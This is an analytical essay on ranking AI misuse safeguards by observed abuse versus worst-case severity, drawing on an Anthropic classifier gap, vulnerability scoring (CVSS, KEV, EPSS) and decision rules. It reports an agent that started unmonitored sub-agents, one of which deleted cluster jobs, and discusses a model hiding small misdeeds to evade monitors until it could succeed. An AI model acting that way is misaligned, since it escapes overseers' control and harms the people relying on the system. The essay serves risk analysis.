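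A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and also the logging of suspicious requests, so the reviewers would have received no alerts whatever the contractors typed. Because the detection probability was close to zero, a 10% estimate would have stayed at 10% throughout those eleven months.

Nine months into the gap, Anthropic had published its previous risk report, which said it expected periods with its output classifiers down to be rare, but somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available. It was also regularly sending identical test prompts to several of its platforms to check that each blocked the same material. But Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its February assessment, so testing the known platforms more often would not have helped.

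The company still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. The Next Web describes how the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

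This finding is much better evidence than the empty log, but its strength depends on how likely Sonnet 5 was to flag a misuser. If that chance was d, the probability of missing all of k misusers was (1 − d)ᵏ. If we rule out outcomes with a probability below 5%, a search that detects 90% of misusers could have missed at most one among the 50,000 people. With 50% detection it could have missed up to four, and with 5% detection up to 58.

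Sonnet 5 probably had a good chance of flagging a novice who asked openly about a known weapon, but it would have had a much lower chance of flagging someone who worked like the toxin researchers. Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short, which is reassuring if a novice needs weeks of guidance.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Red-teamers are paid to ask for dangerous material, so a malicious red-teamer's transcripts would look much like an honest one's. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired for such a role before April 2026. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found no misuse, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 378, or some 38, could still have been misuse. Reading the other 348 would have narrowed the range, although even a careful reader can hardly tell from a transcript why a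 red-teamer asked for something.

The search also gives no evidence about gaps that Anthropic has not found. The company concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely, and thezvi agrees that this is the main worry. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of an uncovered route left the estimate at 2.3% after six months without observed abuse. If finding one gap led the team to raise that chance to 40%, the estimate would go back up to 4.4%, even though nobody had found any abuse.

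Anthropic had meanwhile given less priority to one of its ways of looking for misuse. In October 2024, it planned four layers of protection against weapons misuse, according to the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). One layer was a set of slower, more thorough classifiers that would examine traffic without delaying the user. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" this review because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize".

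That may have been a reasonable use of staff time. But a review can produce few useful findings either because there is little misuse or because the review is bad at detecting it. Cutting the review back also makes finding nothing later weaker evidence that misuse is rare. It is unclear whether more of this review would have exposed the contractor gap, since the faulty setting also kept flagged traffic from the reviewers.

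By August the company was putting more emphasis on reviewing past requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's move towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a hacking campaign or weapons project may contain no single request that looks harmful. Anthropic had already needed to compare many requests over time to catch several attacks made through customers' compromised accounts.

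### Whether small abuses give warning of large ones

A team might accept that seeing no abuse proves little and still decide to wait, expecting small abuses to come before large ones and leave time to respond. How well this works depends on how many successful attacks it takes to do catastrophic damage. Suppose an attacker needs k attacks, and the developer independently has a 30% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. That is 97% for ten attacks, but 30% for a single attack, which the developer would notice only after the catastrophe had begun.

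Fraud and most hacking are closer to the case with ten attacks, as are chemical weapons if Anthropic is right. A contagious pathogen is closer to the case with one attack.

Hacking offers some support for the argument. Developers who took the November 2025 espionage campaign seriously had up to ten months to prepare before Anthropic reported the same methods in every class of attacker. A week's warning would have been much less useful, because new safeguards take time to build.

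Small failures also give warning only if they are noticeable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. The deletion led people to discover the unmonitored agents. If the agents had quietly copied files instead, Anthropic might still not know about them.

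An attacker who gets only one chance has good reason to avoid small, visible attempts, and thezvi thinks the same could be true of AI models. A model clever enough to understand that a minor misdeed would expose it might hold back until it expected to succeed, so it could be capable of serious harm long before it misbehaved. Anthropic argues, in thezvi's summary, that a model would have to think at length about such a plan before it could succeed even once, and that monitors would catch it at some point. Thezvi doubts this, partly because developers already detect and tolerate lesser misbehaviour and might not recognise the dangerous kind as different.

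For a pandemic, the warning would have to come from the preparations. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. If a novice also needs sustained help, a developer has many chances to notice before anybody makes a virus. Noticing depends on someone keeping and reading the conversations, which no developer can do for a downloaded model. Early warning also fails if a novice can get a workable plan in a single session, which Anthropic concedes is possible. The chance of early warning therefore supports building detection early, but it is a poor reason to postpone safeguards against a harm that one release could cause.

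### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

Some disasters cannot appear in any record because they would kill everyone who could keep one. If 1,000 civilisations each face a 50% chance of extinction over a century, and another 1,000 each face a 1% chance, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second will survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation will find no extinction in their archives, so they cannot use those archives to tell which group their own civilisation belongs to.

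Philosophers disagree about whether historians may count their own survival as evidence that the risk of extinction is low. About two-thirds of the surviving civilisations belong to the safer group, which some philosophers would take as a reason for a survivor to expect to be in it. They would count a clean record going back many centuries in full, as the rule of three assumes. Others reply that nobody could have observed their own extinction, so even a record that long should not change the estimate.

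This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation limit what the observer can see. Philosophers also call it anthropic bias, a term unrelated to the company Anthropic. When discussing Anthropic's estimate of 0.2% a year, thezvi warns of this effect.

The survivorship effect is small unless a disaster would remove nearly all observers. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would leave most people alive to record it, so the absence of an engineered pandemic from history is ordinary evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a new pathogen could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19 but considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. If that is right, survivorship hardly distorts the biological record. It matters much more for the few failure modes that could end humanity, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. For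 those, the clean record is weak evidence even on the first view, because capable models have existed for only a few years. A team should therefore rely on threat models, tests and near misses.

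## What software security learned from ranking flaws both ways

Teams that maintain ordinary software face the same choice, with far more evidence. Most publicly disclosed security flaws are numbered in a register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which has more than 318,000 entries according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. No team can fix them all promptly. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies that typically fixed about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. But sensors recorded attacks on only 6.4% of published flaws between July 2016 and December 2022, so a team that chooses well can leave most of the list for later.

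Attackers use thousands of different software flaws, so researchers can check which ranking would have picked out the ones attackers chose. Nobody can yet do this for the failure modes of AI models.

### A severity score, a list of abuse and a forecast

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An assessor records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a victim's help, and how badly it would compromise the system's data and operation. A formula turns these ratings into a score, and 7 or more counts as high. The basic score doesn't account for how likely an attack is or where the software runs, so a flaw gets the same score in a hospital as on a hobbyist's website.

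The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started it in November 2021, after repeated incidents in which organisations had left well-known flaws unpatched. Civilian federal agencies had to fix every listed flaw within a set time, usually three weeks.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a machine-learning model that considers signs such as the flaw's age, its vendor and whether attack code is public. The model is trained on attacks that network sensors have recorded, including attempts that failed or hit targets that never had the flaw. EPSS can therefore use past attacks to estimate the risk for flaws that nobody has attacked yet.

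### What each rule catches and what it costs

Researchers compare these rules on two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. If a team fixes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 60 of them, its efficiency is 60%. If attackers exploit 150 flaws altogether, its coverage is 40%.

Jacobs and colleagues, who develop EPSS, ranked all flaws published as of 1 December 2022 and counted attacks over the next 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but that meant fixing about 110,000, or 58.1% of all published flaws. A team using EPSS could have reached the same coverage by fixing just under 14,000. Attackers exploited 53.2% of the flaws in the KEV catalog that month, but the catalog covered only 5.9% of all exploited flaws, because it listed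 fewer than 900 and sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar advantage over CVSS for the 2025 version. About 6% of the flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were attacked within 30 days, compared with 47% of those that EPSS selected at roughly the same coverage. Both tests favour EPSS somewhat because they use the kind of sensor data that the model learned from. Sensors also miss attacks they haven't been programmed to recognise, and they are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment.

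Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) combined the three in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*. Their rule selects a flaw if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088 (an 8.8% chance of exploitation). They tested the rule on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Their record of abuse was 90 flaws that security companies had publicly reported as exploited. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's percentages.

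| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws caught, of 90 | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 16,182 | 81 | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| In the KEV catalog | about 105 | 78 | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | about 900 | 44 | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| KEV or EPSS, and CVSS of 7 or more | about 850 | 77 | 9.1% | 85.6% |

The combination was 18 times as efficient as CVSS, but the KEV catalog alone beat the combination on both measures. KEV caught 41 of the 48 exploited flaws that Shimizu and Hashimoto credit to the combination, and EPSS caught the other seven, although they say neither would have caught any of the 48 individually. Adding EPSS to the catalog therefore gained seven flaws, and the severity filter then removed eight. Shimizu and Hashimoto think two of those eight may have deserved urgent attention.

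The catalog's coverage was 5.9% in one study and 86.7% in the other, mainly because the researchers counted different things as exploitation. Sensors register thousands of automated probes, including failed ones, while security companies write reports about break-ins they consider important. CISA hears about many of the same break-ins. Shimizu and Hashimoto also used the catalog from the end of their study period, when it already included flaws that attackers had exploited during that period. Their result shows agreement between two records of abuse, which is much easier to achieve than predicting the next attack.

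A stricter test uses only information a team could have had at the time. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) had each rule select 5% of flaws 30 days after publication, then counted how many of those CISA added to its catalog over the following 180 days. Of the 40 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 that CISA added in that window, EPSS had selected 16 and CVSS 5. Random selection would have included about two. Of the 11 such flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, CVSS had selected 4 and EPSS 3.

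That reversal may be an accident of how the researchers broke ties. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so at most 101 are possible, and many severe flaws share the same few scores. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8, and the researchers gave those places to the flaws published earliest. Breaking the ties differently could have produced anywhere from three to nine catches in 2025, and from one to five in early 2026.

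In both periods, the two rules together missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed. But splitting effort between them did about as well as going twice as far down the better list, which is useful to a team that cannot know in advance which list that will be. The two 2025 lists together contained 3,570 different flaws, including 19 of CISA's 40. A single list of double length would have included 20 using EPSS or 9 using CVSS. In early 2026, the two lists together included 5 of CISA's 11, compared with 3 for a double-length EPSS list and 5 for a double-length CVSS list. This is weak evidence, though, because the second period had so few cases.

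### The forecast before a flaw reached the catalog

*Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) examined the EPSS scores of 250 flaws just before CISA listed them between March 2023 and July 2024. More than two-thirds scored below 36%, the threshold that balances efficiency and coverage in the 2023 EPSS paper. Among 57 critical flaws published in 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low scores before listing, mostly in single digits. Another six scored around 36% and jumped the day after CISA listed them. *FORGE* (2026) cites a later study by Gordeychik that followed scores over time and found the same pattern.

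The scores looked better for older critical flaws, nearly all of which scored high before they entered the catalog. But some of these flaws had already been under attack for years. One flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program, scored 90% from March 2023 and entered the catalog in May 2024. That score was hardly a prediction, because a security company had reported widespread attacks on the flaw in the winter of 2020–21.

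EPSS scores also change for reasons other than attacks. When somebody withdrew a public attack tool for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program, the flaw's score in an earlier version of EPSS fell by more than 30 points. The score recovered when the tool reappeared about 25 days later. The flaw had not changed, and people were publishing new variants of the attack code throughout.

The low scores in Parla's results may have been correct. If 200,000 flaws each have a 0.1% chance of exploitation in a given month, attackers will exploit about 200 of them, and every one will have had a low score beforehand. Parla also looked only at flaws that ended up in the catalog, so the study cannot measure efficiency. But it does show that a team that acts only on high scores will usually be late for new flaws, because the forecast depends on signs that often appear once attackers are already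 interested.

### How a flaw gets into the catalog

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, explains in a 2026 paper for the security company runZero that a flaw must meet four conditions to be listed. It must have a number in the public register. CISA must have evidence that somebody exploited it, from its own observations or from sources it trusts. The flaw must matter to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly. There must also be a reasonable way to fix the flaw or limit the damage.

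The last condition kept a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus out of the catalog. Attackers had exploited it, and the National Security Agency had published a guide to limiting the danger, but following the guide took effort and expertise. When no simple fix exists, CISA can tell agencies to stop using a product, but telling millions of federal employees to stop using Windows was not practical. The flaw was still missing in early 2026, so anyone who treated the catalog as a complete record of exploited flaws would have wrongly concluded that nobody had exploited this one.

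The catalog also depends on who reports attacks. Some vendors share details quickly because they want customers to install the fix, while others hold back to protect their reputation. CISA also has reason to be cautious, because every entry creates work for more than 100 agencies and a mistaken one would damage its credibility. A 2018 flaw in a Sierra Wireless router entered the catalog only in December 2025.

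VulnCheck, a private company, keeps a similar list, but it can include flaws that have no fix or aren't relevant to the US government. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 4,599 flaws on VulnCheck's list and 1,513 on CISA's. Both lists record real exploitation, but a team that relied on CISA's would miss two-thirds of the flaws on VulnCheck's.

A flaw can be in the catalog without being severe. Beardsley found that only 483 (32%) of the 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026 would let an attacker break straight into a system over the network, without a login or any action by the victim. Many of the others work only if the victim opens a malicious page or the attacker is already inside the system. Of all the entries, 245 have a CVSS rating of medium or low.

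The ten entries with the lowest EPSS scores that day were all flaws in Apple products. Attackers tend to use such flaws against a few chosen people, often journalists and civil rights activists in repressive countries. Delaying the fixes is reasonable for most companies but not for an activist. EPSS forecasts how likely an attack is somewhere on the internet, but not who the victims will be.

A team does not always have to wait for a listing, however, because public attack tools often appear days, weeks or even years before CISA adds a flaw to its catalog. By January 2026, the free toolkit Metasploit included tools for 464 of the catalog's entries. A published tool is weaker evidence than a confirmed break-in, but it does not depend on a victim coming forward.

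### New deadlines for faster attacks

In June 2026, CISA replaced the rule that had made the catalog binding on federal agencies. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued that defenders cannot take weeks to patch systems "that can be autonomously exploited en masse" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive).

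The new directive bases each deadline on four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether success would give the attacker total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers.

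An agency now has three days to fix a flaw with no known exploitation if outsiders can reach the system, the attack can be automated, and a successful attack would give total control. A known exploited flaw that meets none of those three conditions gets 14 days, so severity and exposure can now outrank observed abuse. Abuse still counts for a lot, because adding a flaw to the catalog shortens the deadline in seven of the eight possible combinations of those conditions. In the eighth, the deadline is already three days, but the agency must also check whether an attacker has got in.

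FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for the US government, went further by requiring cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence to the contrary (FedRAMP, 2026). A lack of information therefore shortens the deadline.

AI-driven attacks have changed the official rules, but nobody knows yet whether the new rules work, because agencies don't have to start meeting the deadlines until 7 December 2026. Cybersecurity Dive points out that many agencies have small security teams, and that vendors sometimes need more than three days to produce a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a system it depends on. CISA will review the deadlines every year and may shorten them.

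Outside government, the order in which teams fix flaws has changed less. According to O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*, Anthropic's April 2026 security guide advises teams to patch the flaws in the KEV catalog first and use EPSS to prioritize the rest. Anthropic thus recommends starting with observed exploitation for ordinary software, although it blocks biology questions because of a catastrophe that has not occurred.

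### How far the comparison with AI holds

The two positions are compatible because software flaws and model failure modes can cause harm differently. When attackers exploit a software flaw, the first victims' losses are usually limited, and everyone else can learn from them. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same product and attackers break into 50 of them before CISA lists the flaw. The other 9,950 can still protect themselves by patching promptly. Much AI-assisted fraud is similar because a developer that discovers one network of fake dating apps can protect the people the next one would have targeted. After the release of a pandemic pathogen, there may be no such chance to protect others. The software evidence therefore supports ranking safeguards against fraud and most hacking mainly by observed exploitation, but it offers little guidance on harms that a single release could make irreversible.

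Coverage and efficiency have a related weakness because both count every exploited flaw equally. A rule that caught 39 of 40 exploited flaws would have 97.5% coverage even if the one it missed did more damage than the other 39 combined. That may be tolerable for software, where a single flaw rarely causes most of the total loss. To make such a percentage useful for AI models, a team would have to weight each failure mode by the harm it could do.

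AI also has far fewer failure modes than software has flaws. EPSS version 3 drew on 6.4 million observations of attacks on 12,243 flaws, while the MIT tracker sorts all recorded AI harm into 24 subdomains. Nobody can train a forecasting model on two dozen categories, some of which have never produced a serious case. An AI version of EPSS might still work for smaller units that recur often, such as jailbreak techniques or types of suspicious account. Developers have thousands of examples of these and can check within weeks whether a forecast was right.

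Failure modes also overlap, unlike numbered flaws, each of which is a specific defect in a specific product. A romance scam with a cloned voice could count as fraud, impersonation or emotional manipulation. A team that split fraud into ten failure modes and left biological weapons as one could make its record look better under an exploitation-led rule without protecting any more people. A team should therefore settle its list of failure modes before it compares rankings.

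Repair also differs, because a patch usually removes a software flaw, while refusal training or a classifier only makes a harmful answer less likely. The closest parallels in software are flaws in shared components, such as Log4Shell, or Heartbleed, which was in a common encryption library. These components are inside hundreds or thousands of products, often without the owner's knowledge, and Beardsley expects the flaws to persist for years whatever deadline the government sets. But a company that hosts its own AI model can change a safeguard for every user at once, while a software vendor has to wait for each customer to install a patch. AI developers lose this advantage once people can download the model.

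A record of AI abuse would depend on reporting and repair in almost the same way as the catalog does. If a safeguards team records only the abuse it knows how to stop, its hardest problems will disappear from the record, as BlackLotus did from CISA's. The team should therefore keep its record of abuse separate from its list of planned work, and record abuse even when no acceptable safeguard exists.

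Severity labels cause the same problem in both fields. If a team rates a third of its failure modes "catastrophic" but can work on only a few, the label doesn't determine which ones it works on, just as a score of 9.8 did not determine which flaws made the CVSS list. The team's real ranking is then whatever it uses to choose among them, whether likelihood, cost or the order in which somebody wrote them down, and the team should state it openly.

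CISA's new deadlines also suggest how to treat a severe failure mode with no recorded abuse. A team can ask whether untrusted users can reach the capability, whether one person could use it at scale, and how much damage successful abuse would do. If the answers are bad enough, the team can start work before any abuse is recorded. FedRAMP's default of assuming the worst about untested software flaws is harder to copy. It means some hurried patching for a cloud provider, but applying it to every untested model capability could block a great deal of legitimate research.

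## Combining frequency and severity in one ranking

After counting observed abuse and estimating unobserved harm, a team has two lists of risks to cover from one budget. It can combine them by multiplying probability by loss, adding separate scores, requiring protection above a fixed severity, reserving money for unobserved risks, or minimizing the worst outcome. These rules suit different decisions, and a team can use more than one.

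### Multiplying and adding

A team can rank failure modes by expected harm, which is the probability of each failure multiplied by the loss from it. This works best when the team has at least a rough figure for both. To choose between safeguards, the team multiplies the expected harm by the share of it that each safeguard would prevent, then divides by the safeguard's cost. This gives the expected harm averted per dollar.

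Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, take a similar approach to AI systems that act with little human oversight. They multiply the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average size of that harm. They show that when spending has diminishing returns, a budget prevents the most loss if the last dollar spent on each kind of protection averts the same amount of loss.

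Because the factors multiply, each safeguard changes the value of the others. Srivastava and Sah's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update revived old code. They assume a 98% chance of failure, a 90% chance that a failure leads to harm, and $500 million at stake, which gives an expected loss of about $441 million. Better testing that cut the chance of failure to 10% would save about $396 million. But if the firm had already installed kill switches and required human approval, cutting the chance that a failure leads to harm to 15%, the same testing would save only $66 million. A team should therefore recalculate its ranking after each safeguard it builds. Srivastava and Sah worked backwards from the actual loss to get the 98%, so nobody could have used it as a forecast.

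Guru and colleagues calculated a risk score for each of their 832 banned accounts by adding, rather than multiplying, scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. They explain this choice with two cases. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces self-spreading attack code. Multiplying would give a score of zero because the user intended no harm, even though the model has built something dangerous. In the second, a user with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, but investigators know of no victim. Multiplying would again give zero, and investigators would overlook the account while they could still prevent an attack.

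Suppose investigators rate each component from 0 to 10. The malware writer might get 9, 9 and 0, and a petty offender 3, 3 and 3. Adding puts the malware writer ahead by 18 to 9, while multiplying puts the petty offender ahead by 27 to 0.

However, a sum can be high even when an indispensable ingredient is missing. An attacker might score 10 for profile and 10 for impact but 0 for the model's contribution, because the model gave no useful help. That total of 20 exceeds the malware writer's 18, yet no safeguard on the model could have reduced the harm. A team also cannot sensibly divide such a score by a cost, because an account that scores 60 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The ranking does seem to depend little on technical skill.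 When they removed that ingredient, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96).

Adding frequency and severity scores suits choosing which accounts to investigate first, because overlooking a dangerous account is far worse than spending an hour on a harmless one. Multiplying is better for setting budgets, as long as nobody enters zero for a quantity they don't know. If a team thinks a third of the people who build working malware go on to use it, it should multiply by a third.

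A team might instead rate frequency and severity from 1 to 5 and add the two ratings. If each additional point means ten times as much, the ratings are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying frequency by severity. But a five-point scale covers only a factor of 10,000. A pandemic that costs $10 trillion does a billion times as much damage as a $10,000 scam, so the scale would understate the difference by a factor of 100,000.

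Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, avoid numerical severity scores because people who label incidents often score the same incident differently. They use only the order of severity levels and measure how concentrated each type of harm is across them. On their data, political and physical harms most urgently need attention. This is a reasonable way to handle unreliable labels, but a team cannot use the order alone to work out how many scams are as bad as one pandemic, and incident data include no AI-assisted pandemic to rank.

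### Floors, reserves and worst cases

A severity floor makes protection mandatory for every failure mode whose plausible worst outcome exceeds a set level, such as 10,000 deaths. It requires no probability estimate, and it stops a team from neglecting a possible catastrophe to prevent many small harms. It suits losses that nobody could compensate for. But a floor doesn't limit the cost of protection or rank the failure modes above it. It also gives people a reason to argue that a worst case falls just below the set level.

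A team that rates several kinds of harm should compare the highest rating, rather than the average, with the floor. A failure mode that scores 5 for deaths, 1 for lost money and 1 for lost privacy averages 2.3, which makes it look mild. Srivastava and Sah similarly take the maximum of three ratings of how automated a system is, because one weak point can be enough to let a failure through.

Reserving a share of the budget, say 20%, for unobserved risks protects that work from cuts whenever a new kind of fraud makes the news. It also caps spending based on speculative estimates. The reserve is therefore a useful compromise for a team that can't agree on the probabilities. However, the percentage is arbitrary, and safeguards often can't be funded in small increments. If the annual budget is $50 million, the reserve is $10 million, so a $40 million safeguard would take four years of saving unless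 the team can start with a cheaper version.

The last rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) examines when this makes sense if people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they didn't know the probabilities, but A might look better if they learned that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million.

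Gardiner builds on John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains given up by choosing the cautious option, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the riskier one. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein's main objection is that the condition about gains rarely holds in real policy. Maximin, applied strictly to AI, would rule out any model that could conceivably help make a pathogen, along with all the medical research it could speed up. Sunstein also points out that nuclear power and genetically modified crops used to be standard examples in favour of the rule, and both now look badly dated.

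Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the team loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best case of 10 and a worst case of −5, and another has 15 and −6. Under maximin, the team chooses the first. That is sensible if the drop from −5 to −6 means death rather than survival, but not if it is a minor nuisance and 15 is much better than 10. A team can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities, but it needs to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

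### A worked example

The figures in this table are illustrative. Costs are yearly, and the pandemic probability counts only pandemics that would not happen without the model's help.

| Failure mode | Frequency | Loss per case | Expected harm a year | Safeguard cost | Share prevented | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 5,000 a year | $10,000 | $50m | $5m | 20% | 2 |
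| Intrusions | 40 a year | $5m | $200m | $20m | 25% | 2.5 |
| Pandemic | Never seen; between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year | $10 trillion | $100m to $10bn | $40m | 50% | 1.25 to 125 |

A team that ranked threats by number of cases would start with scams, one that ranked them by total recorded losses with intrusions, and one that ranked them by worst-case severity with the pandemic. The pandemic safeguard could come first or last in a ranking by harm averted per dollar.

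To match the intrusion safeguard's 2.5, the pandemic safeguard has to avert 2.5 × $40 million = $100 million a year. It prevents half of a $10 trillion loss, so the required probability is $100 million / $5 trillion, or 1 in 50,000. The team therefore only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 1 in 50,000, without agreeing on an exact value.

Sunstein calls a related method breakeven analysis. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody knows where in that range they fall. The pandemic safeguard passes this test because it costs $40 million and averts $50 million in expected harm even at the lowest probability. With $65 million, the team should build all three safeguards, so it needs a ranking only because it has less.

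Replacing the range with an average requires an assumption about how likely each probability is, and the evidence doesn't establish that. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the pandemic safeguard averts about $63 per dollar on average. If each tenfold step is equally likely, the average is about $27. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary to assume equal likelihoods when nobody knows the probabilities. Both averages put the pandemic safeguard first, but the team should not present either as a measurement.

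The budget can also change the choice. With exactly $40 million, the team can buy either the pandemic safeguard or the other two, which together cost $25 million and avert $60 million. The pandemic safeguard averts more than that if the probability is above about 1 in 83,000. Between 1 in 83,000 and 1 in 62,500, it averts the least per dollar of the three but is still the best use of the money, unless the team can do something useful with the $15 million left over from buying the other two.

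Splitting a safeguard into stages often makes the decision easier. Suppose a basic pandemic classifier costs $10 million and prevents 30% of the harm, and an upgrade costs another $30 million and prevents another 20%. At the lowest probability, the basic version averts $3 of expected harm per dollar spent, which beats the intrusion safeguard, while the upgrade averts only 67 cents. The team should therefore build the basic version whichever probability it believes, and debate only the upgrade. The upgrade beats the intrusion safeguard if the probability is above about 1 in 27,000.

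### When the safeguard works less well than planned

The 50% effectiveness in the table may be too optimistic. If jailbreaks or gaps in coverage reduce it to 10%, the pandemic safeguard needs a probability above 1 in 10,000 to rank above the intrusion one. An error in effectiveness matters as much as a proportionally equal error in probability, and the team can measure effectiveness much more easily.

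The safeguard may also cost legitimate users more than it costs the developer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of restrictions on virology that might hinder bioterrorists but also students and scientists who want to fight disease. Suppose blocked answers cost 80,000 researchers an average of $2,000 a year each, or $160 million in total. The team should subtract this loss from the harm averted, since it doesn't come out of the team's budget. Below a probability of about 1 in 31,000, the classifier then does more harm than good even if it costs nothing to build. The loss could be far higher if the blocked research would have produced a vaccine.

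Rival models also reduce a safeguard's benefit. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. If an equally capable model without safeguards appears after four months and every attacker switches to it, the safeguard prevents only a third of the harm it would otherwise have prevented that year.

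| Change to the pandemic safeguard | Harm averted per dollar | Overtakes intrusions above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 to 125 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Prevents 10% instead of 50% | 0.25 to 25 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Costs researchers $160m a year | −2.75 to 121 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| Unprotected rival after four months | 0.42 to 42 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| All three | −3.9 to 4.3 | about 1 in 1,300 |

With all three changes, the pandemic safeguard ranks first only near the top of the range. Even someone who is sure the threat is serious may therefore be wrong to fund this safeguard, and might do better to make it more accurate first.

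The team has to apply the same discounts to the other two safeguards. Rival models probably weaken protection against scams even more, because a fraudster doesn't need a frontier model to write romance-scam messages. If three-quarters of the blocked scammers continue with another model, the scam safeguard falls from 2 to 0.5 and is no longer worthwhile. A developer that cites rival models only as a reason to neglect biology is applying the argument selectively.

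### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Some people put the worst-case loss far above $10 trillion because they also count everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. If there would have been 100 trillion such people, valued at $10 million each, the loss is $10²¹. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that loss each year gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A $40 million safeguard that halved the risk would avert $12.50 of expected loss per dollar spent and outrank protection against 40 real intrusions. The ranking would then depend on a made-up probability, since nobody could tell whether the true one was one in a trillion or a thousand times smaller.

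Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid this without accepting something else that seems wrong. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower still, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of winning an unimaginably long life.

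Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends all the trades. They call it timid if it rejects any of them, because that means giving up an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. They prove that every theory must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They also construct a parallel argument for harms. Severity-led ranking becomes reckless if it puts no limit on the size of a loss.

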